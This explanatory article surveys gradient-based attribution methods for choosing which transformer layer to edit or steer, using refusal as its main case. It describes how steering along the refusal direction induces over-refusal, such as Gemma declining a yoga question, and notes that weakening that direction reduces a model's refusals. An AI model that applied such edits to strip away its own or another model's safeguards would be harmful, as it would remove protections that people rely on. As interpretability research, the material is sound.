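# Gradient-based attribution for choosing which transformer layer to edit

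## What is being chosen when one chooses a layer to edit?

A large language model passes text through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, to predict what comes next. Anyone who wants to change its behaviour by editing its internals, without retraining it, has to decide which layer to edit. One way to decide is gradient-based attribution, which uses derivatives to estimate how strongly each layer affects a chosen output. The editor then changes the layer with the largest estimate.

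### From prompt to probability

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it produces longer replies by repeating this step. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

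Inside the model, every token position carries a vector, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position (a list of numbers that stands for the token). Each layer adds to this vector twice. Its attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and its MLP part (a multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two steps for position $i$ and layer $l$ as

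$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

leaving out details such as normalisation. Some models replace the MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of MLPs of which only a few run on any one token. A "layer" is the whole block in either case. Early, middle and late layers are the first, second and last third of the stack, however tall it is. Papers differ on whether the count starts at zero or one, so layer numbers from two papers can be off by one.

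The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the vector that comes out of layer 32 is the original embedding plus 64 additions, two per layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the residual stream is therefore the only channel through which parts of the model in different layers can affect each other. So an edit at layer 10 can affect the output only by changing the vector that layers 11 to 32 read and add to.

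At the top of the stack the model normalises the final vector (roughly, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit $z$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the logarithm of a token's probability is its log-probability:

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad \log p(t) = z_t - \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

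Log-probabilities track ratios, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both add about 0.69. Because of the second term in the formula, a token's log-probability can rise while its own logit stays the same, if the logits of other tokens fall. Most of the methods discussed below examine the last position of the prompt, because only that position can draw on the whole prompt and its logits determine the next token.

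### What a gradient is

A gradient is the rate at which one number changes when someone nudges another. Suppose that raising one entry of the residual stream by 0.01 raises the log-probability of "Paris" by 0.03. The rate for that entry is 3. A stream with 4,096 entries has 4,096 such rates at each layer and position, and together they form a vector $g$ of the same length as the activation $h$ (an activation is any vector that the model computes on a given input). For a small change $\delta$ to the activation,

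$$\log p(t \mid h + \delta) \approx \log p(t \mid h) + g \cdot \delta$$

where $g \cdot \delta$ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The word "small" is doing real work here. The layers above $h$ are not linear, and a large edit can take the model somewhere the gradient gives no information about.

Measuring these rates by nudging one entry at a time and rerunning the model would take 131,072 runs for a single position in a model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries per layer. A backward pass avoids this by starting at the log-probability and working down the stack, using the rates at each layer to calculate the rates at the layer below. One forward pass and one backward pass on a prompt therefore give the gradient at every layer. Several formulas can then turn each layer's gradient vector into a single score.

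### Weight edits and steering

One of the two common ways to intervene at a layer is a weight edit, which permanently changes the model's parameters. Much of the work on weight edits concerns facts, where the goal is to change the model's answer to one question and leave everything else alone. ROME, a widely used method, adds the new association through a small update to the weights of one MLP. Researchers check the result with rewrite accuracy (whether the model now gives the new answer) and locality (whether unrelated answers stay the same).

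Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the parameters. The vector is usually a difference of means, which is the average activation on examples that show a behaviour minus the average on examples that don't. A multiplier on the vector sets the strength of the steering.

Both kinds of intervention have to be applied at some layer, and the choice of layer can determine whether they work. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) tried to steer Gemma-2-2B, a model with 26 layers, towards Paris on prompts about London. Adding the vector at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Adding it at layer 13, the middle of the stack and a common default, had no effect. The demonstration uses one pair of cities and comes from a single-author preprint, though the result was similar in a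 second model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, where steering worked at layer 13 of 16 but not at layer 8.

How much a poor choice of layer harms a weight edit varies a lot between models. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, used a variant of ROME to edit facts from ZSRE, a set of questions. In GPT-2 XL, average rewrite accuracy was 0.85 for randomly drawn layers and 0.99 for a layer selected with a gradient score. In LLaMA2-7B, the figures were 0.958 and 0.963. A poor choice can also reduce locality. With the same editing method on GPT-2 XL, a rival selection rule led to edits with a locality of 0.64, compared with 0.95 at the better layer.

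Steering requires choosing a strength as well as a layer. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) picked the layer with the largest effect on behaviour, then capped the strength so that three standard benchmarks would lose no more than three percentage points. Two measures not covered by the cap still got worse on average. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, went up by 6.6%, and accuracy on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K fell by about 10 points. Only 14 of the 56 individual conditions showed a clear fall on GSM8K, which is unsurprising with 64 questions. Raj did not consider side effects when choosing the layer, so the experiment leaves open whether a slightly less effective layer would have done less harm.

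### The cost of trying every layer

The obvious way to find the best layer is to edit at each one and measure what happens. This gives the most direct evidence available, and researchers use it as the standard for judging methods that need less compute, but it takes many runs. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) counts 22 candidate layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs for one behaviour in one model. Each run covers a whole validation set, and if the behaviour shows up only in free text, a person or an automated grader must also score the replies.

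The best layer for one model, behaviour or prompt is not reliably the best for another. Raj found that the best layers for seven behaviours were between 11 and 16 in three models with 32 layers, but between 17 and 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has only 28. Even within one model and one behaviour, the best layer varies with the prompt. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Where to Steer*, compared the best layer for each prompt with the best fixed layer and found an average gap of 3.8 layers in Llama-2-7B (32 layers) and 6.5 in Qwen-1.5-14B (40 layers). Editing several layers at once makes the search larger, since there are 4,960 ways to pick three layers out of 32.

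A gradient score looks attractive because it needs only a forward and a backward pass on each of a modest set of prompts, with no edits to make, test and undo. Datta and colleagues timed their gradient score at roughly 30 to more than 60 times faster than a brute-force search on GPT-2 XL. Some scores that don't use gradients also take little computation. Billa's score needs no backward pass and takes about a thirtieth of the computation of a layer search in a model with 32 layers. Hundia and colleagues score layers from the activations they already collected to build the steering vector. A score doesn't have to identify the best layer by itself to be useful. Hundia and colleagues used theirs to shortlist three layers, tested only those, and recovered a median of 97% of the achievable gain on multiple-choice questions with 15 runs instead of 110.

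### Refusal and over-refusal

Refusal is the behaviour examined most closely below. Chat models learn during training to decline requests that could cause harm, usually with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Declining harmless requests is called over-refusal, and too much of it makes a model useless, even if it is safe. People may therefore edit a model to strengthen its refusal of harmful requests or to reduce over-refusal.

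Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction, which became the field's standard tool. They took the mean activation on harmful instructions, which the models refuse, and subtracted the mean on harmless ones, which the models answer. This gave a candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position, using several positions after the instruction, and they selected the best by testing on held-out prompts. Adding that vector at the layer it came from made 13 chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. Weakening the direction reduces refusal, which is further evidence that the behaviour depends on it.

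A program can count refusals across thousands of replies by searching for stock phrases, but Arditi and colleagues warn that this does not show whether a reply is coherent. The measurement method also affects which layer looks good. Raj selected refusal layers on two-option questions, where steering worked well. In free text, steering towards refusal left the average refusal score at 2.51 on a scale from 0 to 4, slightly below the unsteered 2.62. An AI judge scored only 24 prompts per model, so the small drop may mean little, but the scores did not show the hoped-for increase. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, also took refusal as their test case. They used gradient approximations because testing each connection inside the model directly would have taken too much compute.

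### Readable, active, and best to edit

People who say a behaviour "lives" in certain layers tend to conflate three things: where information about the behaviour can be read, where that information affects the output, and where an edit changes the behaviour most cleanly. These can be very different layers.

Reading a layer usually means training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the activations. A probe can succeed at layers that are useless for steering. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's probe distinguished the groups of prompts with over 93% accuracy at all 26 layers, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A good probe also doesn't identify what to change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that, in a test on the errors of medical language models, a probe and a set of difference-of-means vectors pointed in different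 directions but sorted the errors about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%, with chance at about a third).

Finding where information affects the output requires intervening on it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe relied on with the features the model's own output was sensitive to. Removing features common to both sets flipped the model's output far more often than removing features that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's prediction but not the model's behaviour. *Line of Sight* (2025) tested a model that describes pictures and found that blanking out the image positions at an early layer wrecked the descriptions. Blanking them out at layers from about halfway up made almost no difference, presumably because the model had already moved the information it needed to other positions.

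The best layer to edit is a further question, because an edit must persist through the later layers to affect the output. *Stories in Space* (2026) describes steering at layer 9, which the researchers chose because their probes worked well there. The effect was visible at that layer but faded within a few layers and never changed the model's behaviour. Spreading the steering over a range of layers did affect the output.

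Papers disagree on how well readability predicts the best layer to steer. Billa used the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to an intermediate layer and checks whether the right token ranks first. For four of five concept families, the layer where the lens read best was also the best layer for steering, or as good as the best. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, found nearly the reverse. In models with 32 or 42 layers, steering worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the lens could not read the answers until about layers 28 to 32. The two were probably steering different things. Billa pushed towards a particular answer, such as "Paris", which has to line up with the output. Nadaf's vectors carried a task, such as "give the opposite", and steering at an early layer leaves more layers to carry it out. Hundia and colleagues favour readability, since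 their score measures how well the two sets of examples separate at each layer. But they searched only layers 10 to 31, which excludes the early layers where Billa's probe did well and steering failed.

A gradient of the log-probability addresses the second of these questions. It measures how much the output would respond to a small change at a layer, whether or not a probe can read anything there. Choosing a layer to edit on that basis assumes that the response to a small change predicts the effects of a much larger edit, including its side effects.

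## How does a gradient score each layer?

The backward pass produces thousands of derivatives for each layer, and a formula reduces them to a single score. Researchers use several formulas, which can lead to different choices of layer in the same model.

### From prompts to a ranking

The researcher starts with a set of prompts that bring out the behaviour and a target token that stands for it, such as "Sorry" for refusal. For each prompt, the forward pass gives the activations and the backward pass gives the gradient of the target's log-probability at every layer. A formula $s$ reduces each gradient to one number, and the average over $N$ prompts is the layer's score:

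$$S_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s\big(g_l^{(n)}, h_l^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream after layer $l$, and $g_l$ is the gradient of $\log p(t)$ with respect to $h_l$. The researcher ranks the layers by $S_l$, then edits the top one or tests the top few.

Some formulas multiply the gradient by an activation, and the researcher has to choose which one. The stream $h_l$ is the sum of the embedding and everything the first $l$ layers have added. The layer's own addition, $b_l = h_l - h_{l-1}$, includes only what layer $l$ added. Both have the same gradient, because a change to $b_l$ changes $h_l$ by the same amount, but multiplying the gradient by $h_l$ can give a very different score from multiplying it by $b_l$.

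If a layer raises the target's log-probability by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, its average score is zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) therefore take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. The drawback for an editor is that the score no longer shows whether the layer supports the behaviour or works against it.

### Why one backward pass serves every layer

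The backward pass starts at the logits. A small rise in the target's own logit raises its log-probability at a rate of $1 - p(t)$, and a small rise in the logit of any other token $v$ lowers it at a rate of $p(v)$. Multiplying these rates by the unembedding columns $u_v$ gives the gradient at the top of the stack (leaving out the final normalisation):

$$g_L = u_t - \sum_v p(v)\,u_v$$

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) derives the same vector with the signs reversed, because it differentiates the training loss $-\log p(t)$. The paper shows that the target token's own column dominates this vector.

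The remaining gradients come from the way each layer adds to the stream. A nudge to $h_{l-1}$ reaches $h_l$ by two routes: the stream carries it up unchanged, and layer $l$ also reads it and changes what it adds. Let $J_l$ be the Jacobian of layer $l$, the table of rates at which each entry of its addition responds to each entry of its input. Then

$$g_{l-1} = g_l + J_l^{\top} g_l$$

so each gradient is the one above it plus a term for what the layer in between does with its input. To reach layer 1 of a 32-layer model, the computation has to pass through layers 32 to 2, and it produces the gradient at each of them on the way. Asking for all 32 gradients costs no more than asking for the lowest. Training a model uses the same pass, but it keeps the gradients for the weights, whereas a layer score needs those for the activations.

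Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$g_l = g_L + \sum_{k>l} J_k^{\top} g_k$$

The vector $g_L$ therefore appears in the gradient at every layer, as Katz and colleagues point out. The sum is the contribution from later layers, whose outputs depend on $h_l$. This formula applies to the last position of the prompt. At earlier positions $g_L$ is zero, since the logits there don't determine the next token, and the gradient comes entirely from later attention parts that read from those positions. There is no more attention after the final layer, so only the last position has a gradient there.

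### Gradient norm

The gradient norm, $\|g_l\|$, is the length of the gradient vector. It measures the most that a nudge of a given small length can change the log-probability. For a nudge of length $\epsilon$, this maximum is $\epsilon\|g_l\|$, reached only when the nudge points along the gradient.

An edit rarely moves the stream in the best possible direction. A steering vector $v$ of length 1 changes the log-probability at a rate of $g_l \cdot v$, which may be far below the norm of $g_l$. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a vector in a random direction typically gives a rate of about 1/64 of the norm. The norm also doesn't measure what the model has written at that layer, so it can be large at a layer that plays no part in producing the behaviour on these prompts, as long as adding something new there would change the output.

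Taking the norm discards the gradient's direction, which can be useful for steering. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, built vectors for concepts such as gender from pairs of continuations of the same text, for example "she" and "he". They subtracted the loss gradient for one continuation from that for the other and averaged the differences over examples. Across 15 tasks and ten language models, vectors built this way from gradients with respect to activations changed behaviour more than vectors built from the activations themselves, though the latter were better at detecting the concept. This suggests that gradients carry information about intervention that activations lack, although the result concerns which vector to add rather than where to add it.

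### Gradient × activation

To estimate how much the output depends on what the model has already written, the score has to include the activation. The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives there. Let $f(h)$ be the target's log-probability as a function of one activation $h$, with the prompt and the rest of the computation fixed. For a change $\delta$,

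$$f(h+\delta) = f(h) + g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \dots$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as $h$ moves. A first-order estimate keeps $g\cdot\delta$ and drops everything after it. Removing the activation altogether means setting $\delta = -h$, which gives

$$f(h) - f(0) \approx g\cdot h$$

Gradient × activation estimates how much the target's log-probability would fall if the activation were set to zero. A negative value means the activation is lowering the target's log-probability.

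*Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) applies this formula to the residual stream at every layer to find which tokens in a model's written reasoning matter for its answer, so that the model can be trained to reason more briefly. One backward pass gives the scores for every layer and token. The paper compares its method, MIST, with one that ranks tokens by gradient norm at a single layer. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B lost 2.4% of its accuracy with MIST and 11.9% with the gradient norm, averaged over several levels of shortening. This is only weak evidence about layers, because the scores were used to choose tokens and MIST also includes a second score that estimates what each token's activation could contribute by itself.

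Removing the stream is a much bigger intervention than removing one layer's addition. For layer 20, the score $g_l \cdot h_l$ counts everything layers 1 to 19 have written as well as layer 20's own addition, while $g_l \cdot b_l$ counts only that addition. Zero is also an unusual value for an activation. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) repeats a warning from earlier work that setting activations to zero can push a model outside its normal range and break it, even when the component is unimportant.

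### Direct and total effects

A layer can influence the target in two ways. What it writes may go straight up the stream to the logits, which is its direct effect. Later layers may also read what it wrote and respond by writing something different themselves, which is its indirect effect. The total effect is the sum of the two. The formula for $g_l$ separates them, to first order:

$$\underbrace{b_l \cdot g_l}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{b_l \cdot g_L}_{\text{direct}} \;+\; \underbrace{b_l\cdot\sum_{k>l} J_k^{\top} g_k}_{\text{indirect}}$$

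Direct logit attribution uses only the direct effect. It multiplies each layer's addition by the target's unembedding column, which requires no backward pass.

A small example shows how much this can matter. A model has two blocks (layers), a residual stream of two numbers, no normalisation, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "Sorry" and "Sure". The first number in its final vector is the margin, the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure".

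The embedding is $(0.5, 0)$. Block 1 adds $(0.5, 2)$ whatever its input, so the stream becomes $(1, 2)$. Block 2 adds half of the second coordinate to the first. On this prompt it adds $(1, 0)$, and the final vector is $(2, 2)$. The margin is 2, and the probability of "Sorry" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88.

At the top, the gradient of the margin is $(1, 0)$, because the margin depends only on the first coordinate. Below block 2, it is $(1, 0.5)$, because block 2 adds half a unit to the first coordinate for each unit of the second. The gradient is the same at the embedding, because block 1's output doesn't depend on its input. Multiplying each component's addition by $(1, 0)$ gives its direct effect, and multiplying it by the gradient where the component writes gives its total effect.

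| Component | Adds | Direct effect on margin | Total effect on margin | Margin after deletion | Estimated fall in log p | Actual fall in log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Block 1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Block 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.19 |

Block 2 has the largest direct effect, and block 1 has the largest total effect. Deleting the components one at a time confirms the total effects. Deleting block 1 sets the second coordinate to zero, which leaves block 2 nothing to copy and lowers the margin from 2 to 0.5. Deleting block 2 lowers it only to 1. A researcher who used direct logit attribution would edit block 2, even though deleting block 1 lowers the margin more.

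The direct effects add up to the margin of 2, but the total effects add up to 3. The extra unit is the $(1, 0)$ that block 2 writes, which counts towards both block 2 and block 1 because block 1 supplied the number that block 2 copied. Deleting both blocks lowers the margin by 1.5, to 0.5, although their total effects sum to 2.5. Total effects are therefore not shares of a fixed amount, so they can't justify a statement such as "layer 12 accounts for 40% of the behaviour".

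The example uses margins because they keep the arithmetic exact. The log-probability of "Sorry" changes at $1-p$ times the rate of the margin, or about 0.12 times here, so every estimate shrinks by the same factor and the ranking on this prompt stays the same. But the estimates are no longer exact. Deleting block 1 lowers the log-probability by 0.35, nearly twice the estimate of 0.18, because $1-p$ grows as "Sorry" becomes less likely. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends logit differences for related reasons, since most effects are roughly linear and additive in logits, whereas log-probabilities can saturate.

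Other scores rank the same model's layers differently. In margin units, the gradient norm is about 1.12 after the embedding, 1.12 after block 1 and 1 after block 2, so it doesn't distinguish the embedding from block 1. Gradient × activation on the whole stream is 0.5, 2 and 2 at the same points. The two blocks tie because the stream after block 2 still contains block 1's output.

### Attribution patching

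Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one respect. The researcher runs one prompt, replaces an activation with its value from the other, and measures the change in the output. This preserves whatever the two prompts have in common, whereas deleting the activation would remove everything in it, including parts that have nothing to do with the behaviour.

Attribution patching estimates that change with the same first-order formula. If $h$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h'$ its value on the other prompt, then $\delta = h' - h$ and

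$$f(h') - f(h) \approx g\cdot(h' - h)$$

Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*, a write-up of work he began at the AI company Anthropic. Kramár and colleagues trace the underlying expansion to papers from 2016 and 2017. When $h'$ is zero, the method reduces to gradient × activation, apart from the sign.

Suppose the prompt in the two-block example was a harmful request, and block 1 adds $(0.5, 0)$ instead of $(0.5, 2)$ on a similar harmless request. Patching in the harmless value changes block 1's addition by $(0, -2)$, and multiplying by the gradient $(1, 0.5)$ predicts that the margin will fall by 1. Deleting block 1 lowered it by 1.5. The extra 0.5 comes from the first coordinate of block 1's addition, which favours "Sorry" equally on both prompts, so patching leaves it unchanged.

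The direction of the swap also changes what the score measures. Nanda takes the gradient on a "corrupted" prompt, where the model gives a different answer, and estimates how far an activation from the clean prompt would restore the original answer. This tests whether the activation is sufficient for that answer. Kramár and colleagues take the gradient on the clean prompt and estimate how much an activation from the other prompt would disrupt the answer, which is closer to testing whether the original activation is necessary. Because transformers are nonlinear, the two methods can rank layers differently.

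A layer's score also depends on the token position where it is measured. In Nanda's example, the model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". In the corrupted version, Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". Exact patching of the residual stream in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, shows that the information about who gave the bag stays at the name before "gave" until about layers 7 and 8, then moves to the last position. A score measured only at the last position would therefore be near zero for the layers before the move.

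If two prompts have the same length, patching in the other prompt's residual stream at all positions after any layer produces that prompt's output, because the later layers receive exactly what they would have received on that prompt. The exact effect is therefore the same at every layer, and any differences between layers in a first-order estimate of it are approximation errors. A meaningful comparison between layers requires patching either a single position or only what each layer adds to the stream.

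Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the method to edges, the connections through which a later component reads an earlier one's output. Edge attribution patching scores the edge from component $u$ to component $v$ by multiplying the change in $u$'s output by the gradient at $v$'s input. Adding up the scores of all the edges that leave a component gives its ordinary attribution patching score. They scored individual edges to find circuits, small sets of connections that can carry out a task without the rest of the model.

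### Integrated gradients and EAP-IG

All the scores so far use the gradient at a single point, which can be a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit, even though changing $x$ from 2 to 0 would lower the function from 1 to 0.

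Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For entry $i$ the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct answer of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores of all the entries always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property they call completeness.

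A computer approximates the integral by taking gradients at several points on the line. In the two-block model, the exact loss of log-probability from deleting block 1 is 0.35, and the gradient at the starting point gives 0.18. Averaging the gradients taken with one fifth, two fifths, and so on up to all of block 1's addition in place gives 0.31. A single gradient with half of the addition in place gives 0.33, which is closer to the exact value and takes one gradient instead of five. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that, in real models, midpoint gradients gave closer estimates of the exact patching effect than starting-point gradients at most of the places tested inside the network.

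Integrated gradients was designed for inputs, and applying it separately to every component inside a model is expensive because each one needs its own line. Hanna and colleagues avoided this in their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). They draw one line, between the token embeddings of the two prompts, and run the whole model on blends of the two. At each blend, a backward pass supplies the gradients for every edge. The score of an edge from $u$ to $v$ is the change in $u$'s output times the average gradient at $v$'s input:

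$$(z_u' - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

Here $z$ and $z'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $z_u$ and $z_u'$ are $u$'s outputs on those prompts, and $z_v$ is $v$'s input. $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss, such as the negative of a logit difference. Hanna and colleagues found that $m = 5$ steps were enough. The shortcut loses completeness because activations deep inside the model generally don't move in a straight line when the embeddings do.

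"Have Faith in Faithfulness" tested edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) on six language tasks in GPT-2 Small, whose graph has 32,491 edges. It replaced every activation outside a candidate circuit with its value from the corrupted prompt and measured how much of the original performance remained. EAP-IG circuits performed as well as or better than those from plain edge attribution patching, but circuits chosen with exact patching sometimes beat both.

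EAP-IG also works with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. A single gradient taken before any patch would give every component a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum there and so its gradient is zero. EAP-IG uses gradients on blended inputs, where they aren't zero.

Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, used gradient scores to decide which weights to edit to make models refuse specific categories of harmful requests. They ran each request twice, once followed by a stock refusal opening and once by a compliant one, and used EAP-IG to score MLP outputs by their effect on the KL divergence at the last position. They averaged the absolute scores over the pairs and ranked the scores from all layers together, so a layer could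 receive many edits or hardly any.

### How close the estimates come

Researchers can check an attribution patching score against the exact effect it estimates. Syed and colleagues did this for the edges of a small model that completes code documentation. The agreement was weak: the estimates explained about 27% of the variation in the exact effects ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were typically about twice as large. Even so, ranking edges by these estimates recovered the known circuits better than an established search with exact patching on two of three tasks. Estimates that are wrong about the size of effects can therefore still rank roughly the right components at the top, which is enough for making a shortlist.

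Whole layers are harder to approximate than the small components in most of these tests. Nanda found that the approximation works fairly well for small activations, such as the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention part), but poorly for large ones, such as the residual stream.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the second-order term that the Taylor estimate drops. They compare its size with the size of the estimate:

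$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|g\cdot\delta|}$$

When $\tilde{R}$ is well below 1, the estimate is probably sound, but a value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Deleting block 1 in the example gives an $\tilde{R}$ of 0.66, a clear sign that the estimate may be unreliable. The actual error is even larger, at 94% of the estimate, because the terms after the second also contribute. Adding the second-order term improves the estimated fall in log-probability from 0.18 to 0.30, against a true value of 0.35.

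The correction needs one extra backward pass and never builds the full Hessian, which would have nearly 17 million entries for a residual stream of width 4,096. For large changes, Zhang and Wang divide the path into steps and apply the correction at each one. With five steps, this cut the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. In their tests, the curvature of the patched component alone did not predict the error (the correlation was 0.04), and correcting with it was worse than leaving the estimate unchanged. The error depends on how all the layers above respond, so inspecting one layer alone won't show whether its score is reliable.

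The errors may also be concentrated in a few components. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that, in a test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and a component's errors on one set of prompts strongly predicted its errors on another. In that case, measuring a few effects exactly can correct many estimates.

The gradient estimate can also be far off when a layer's direct and indirect effects largely cancel. Suppose a layer directly adds 5 to the target's logit, but its effect on later layers subtracts 4.5, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by just 10%, as 4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues found cases like this in real models. For two components that attribution patching had badly underestimated, the direct effects were 5.35 and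 12.2 times the total effects.

GradDrop addresses this cancellation by repeating the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's addition each time, and averaging the absolute scores. Blocking a layer that causes the cancellation reveals the hidden effect. The same paper also corrects for saturated attention, another source of missed components. GradDrop's extra backward passes use up much of the computation that gradients were meant to save.

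### What the passes cost

Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Gradient norm and gradient × activation need one of each, or the equivalent of about three forward passes per prompt. Attribution patching also needs a forward pass on the second prompt, which brings the total to about four. EAP-IG with five steps takes roughly five times as long as plain edge attribution patching. Applying integrated gradients to each component separately takes far longer. Zhang and Wang put it at about 25 days per task on one GPU for models with 8 billion parameters or more.

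Exact patching takes one forward pass for every component and prompt, so $n$ prompts and $k$ components take $nk$ passes (*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, 2025), while the number of passes for attribution patching grows only with $n$. The speedup depends heavily on $k$. Nanda calculated a speedup of about 30,000 for patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each of 100 positions. Choosing among the model's 48 layers at one position takes 48 forward passes with exact patching and the equivalent of four with attribution patching, so the speedup is only about 12.

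When the candidates are whole layers, exact patching is often feasible, and it avoids attribution patching's approximation errors, which are worst for large activations. To study refusal, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) patched each layer exactly, used attribution patching only to rank the attention heads and MLPs inside the top layers, and then patched the highest-ranked components exactly. With 256 pairs of prompts and the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the layer sweep takes about 8,200 forward passes. Each pass only needs to produce next-token probabilities, whereas testing an edit on written replies takes a pass for every token of every reply.

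## Which token should stand for the behaviour?

Every gradient score is a derivative of a single number, so the scores rank layers by their influence on that number. If the number is the log-probability of "Sorry", the top layer is the one that most influences the word "Sorry". Whether that layer also most influences refusal depends on how closely the word correlates with refusal.

### The candidates

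| Target | Formula | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One token | $\log p(t)$ | Also responds to grammar, format and wording |
| A short phrase | $\sum_k \log p(w_k \mid x, w_{<k})$ | Spread over several positions |
| Target minus contrast | $\log p(t) - \log p(f) = z_t - z_f$ | Depends on the choice of contrast |
| Divergence | $\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$ | Counts every change, wanted or not |
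| Projection on a refusal direction | $\hat r \cdot h_m$ | Can score only the layers up to $m$ |

Here $x$ is the prompt, $w_1, w_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the phrase, and $f$ is the contrasting token, sometimes called a foil. The distributions $p$ and $q$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after a change to its activations. The vector $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $h_m$ is the residual stream after a middle layer $m$.

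A single token is a plausible stand-in for refusal because chat models refuse in so few ways. Llama-3 8B Instruct opens most of its refusals with "I", according to *SDialog* (2025), whereas its replies to harmless requests begin with a wider range of tokens. But "I" can also open "I'd be happy to help". Arditi and colleagues measured refusal with a set $R$ of opening tokens for each model family (only one token for Gemma) and took the log-odds of the set:

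$$\log\sum_{t\in R} p(t) \;-\; \log\sum_{t\notin R} p(t)$$

The set of tokens has to come from the model's own replies. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses the same formula with different tokens for each language. The right tokens also depend on the kind of refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B tends to open with "as" or "there" when it declines a question because it doesn't know the answer, so a target built around "Sorry" would miss those replies.

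The target doesn't have to be the most likely first token. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) points out that the probability of a refusal token can be low for every prompt yet still differ greatly between toxic and ordinary prompts.

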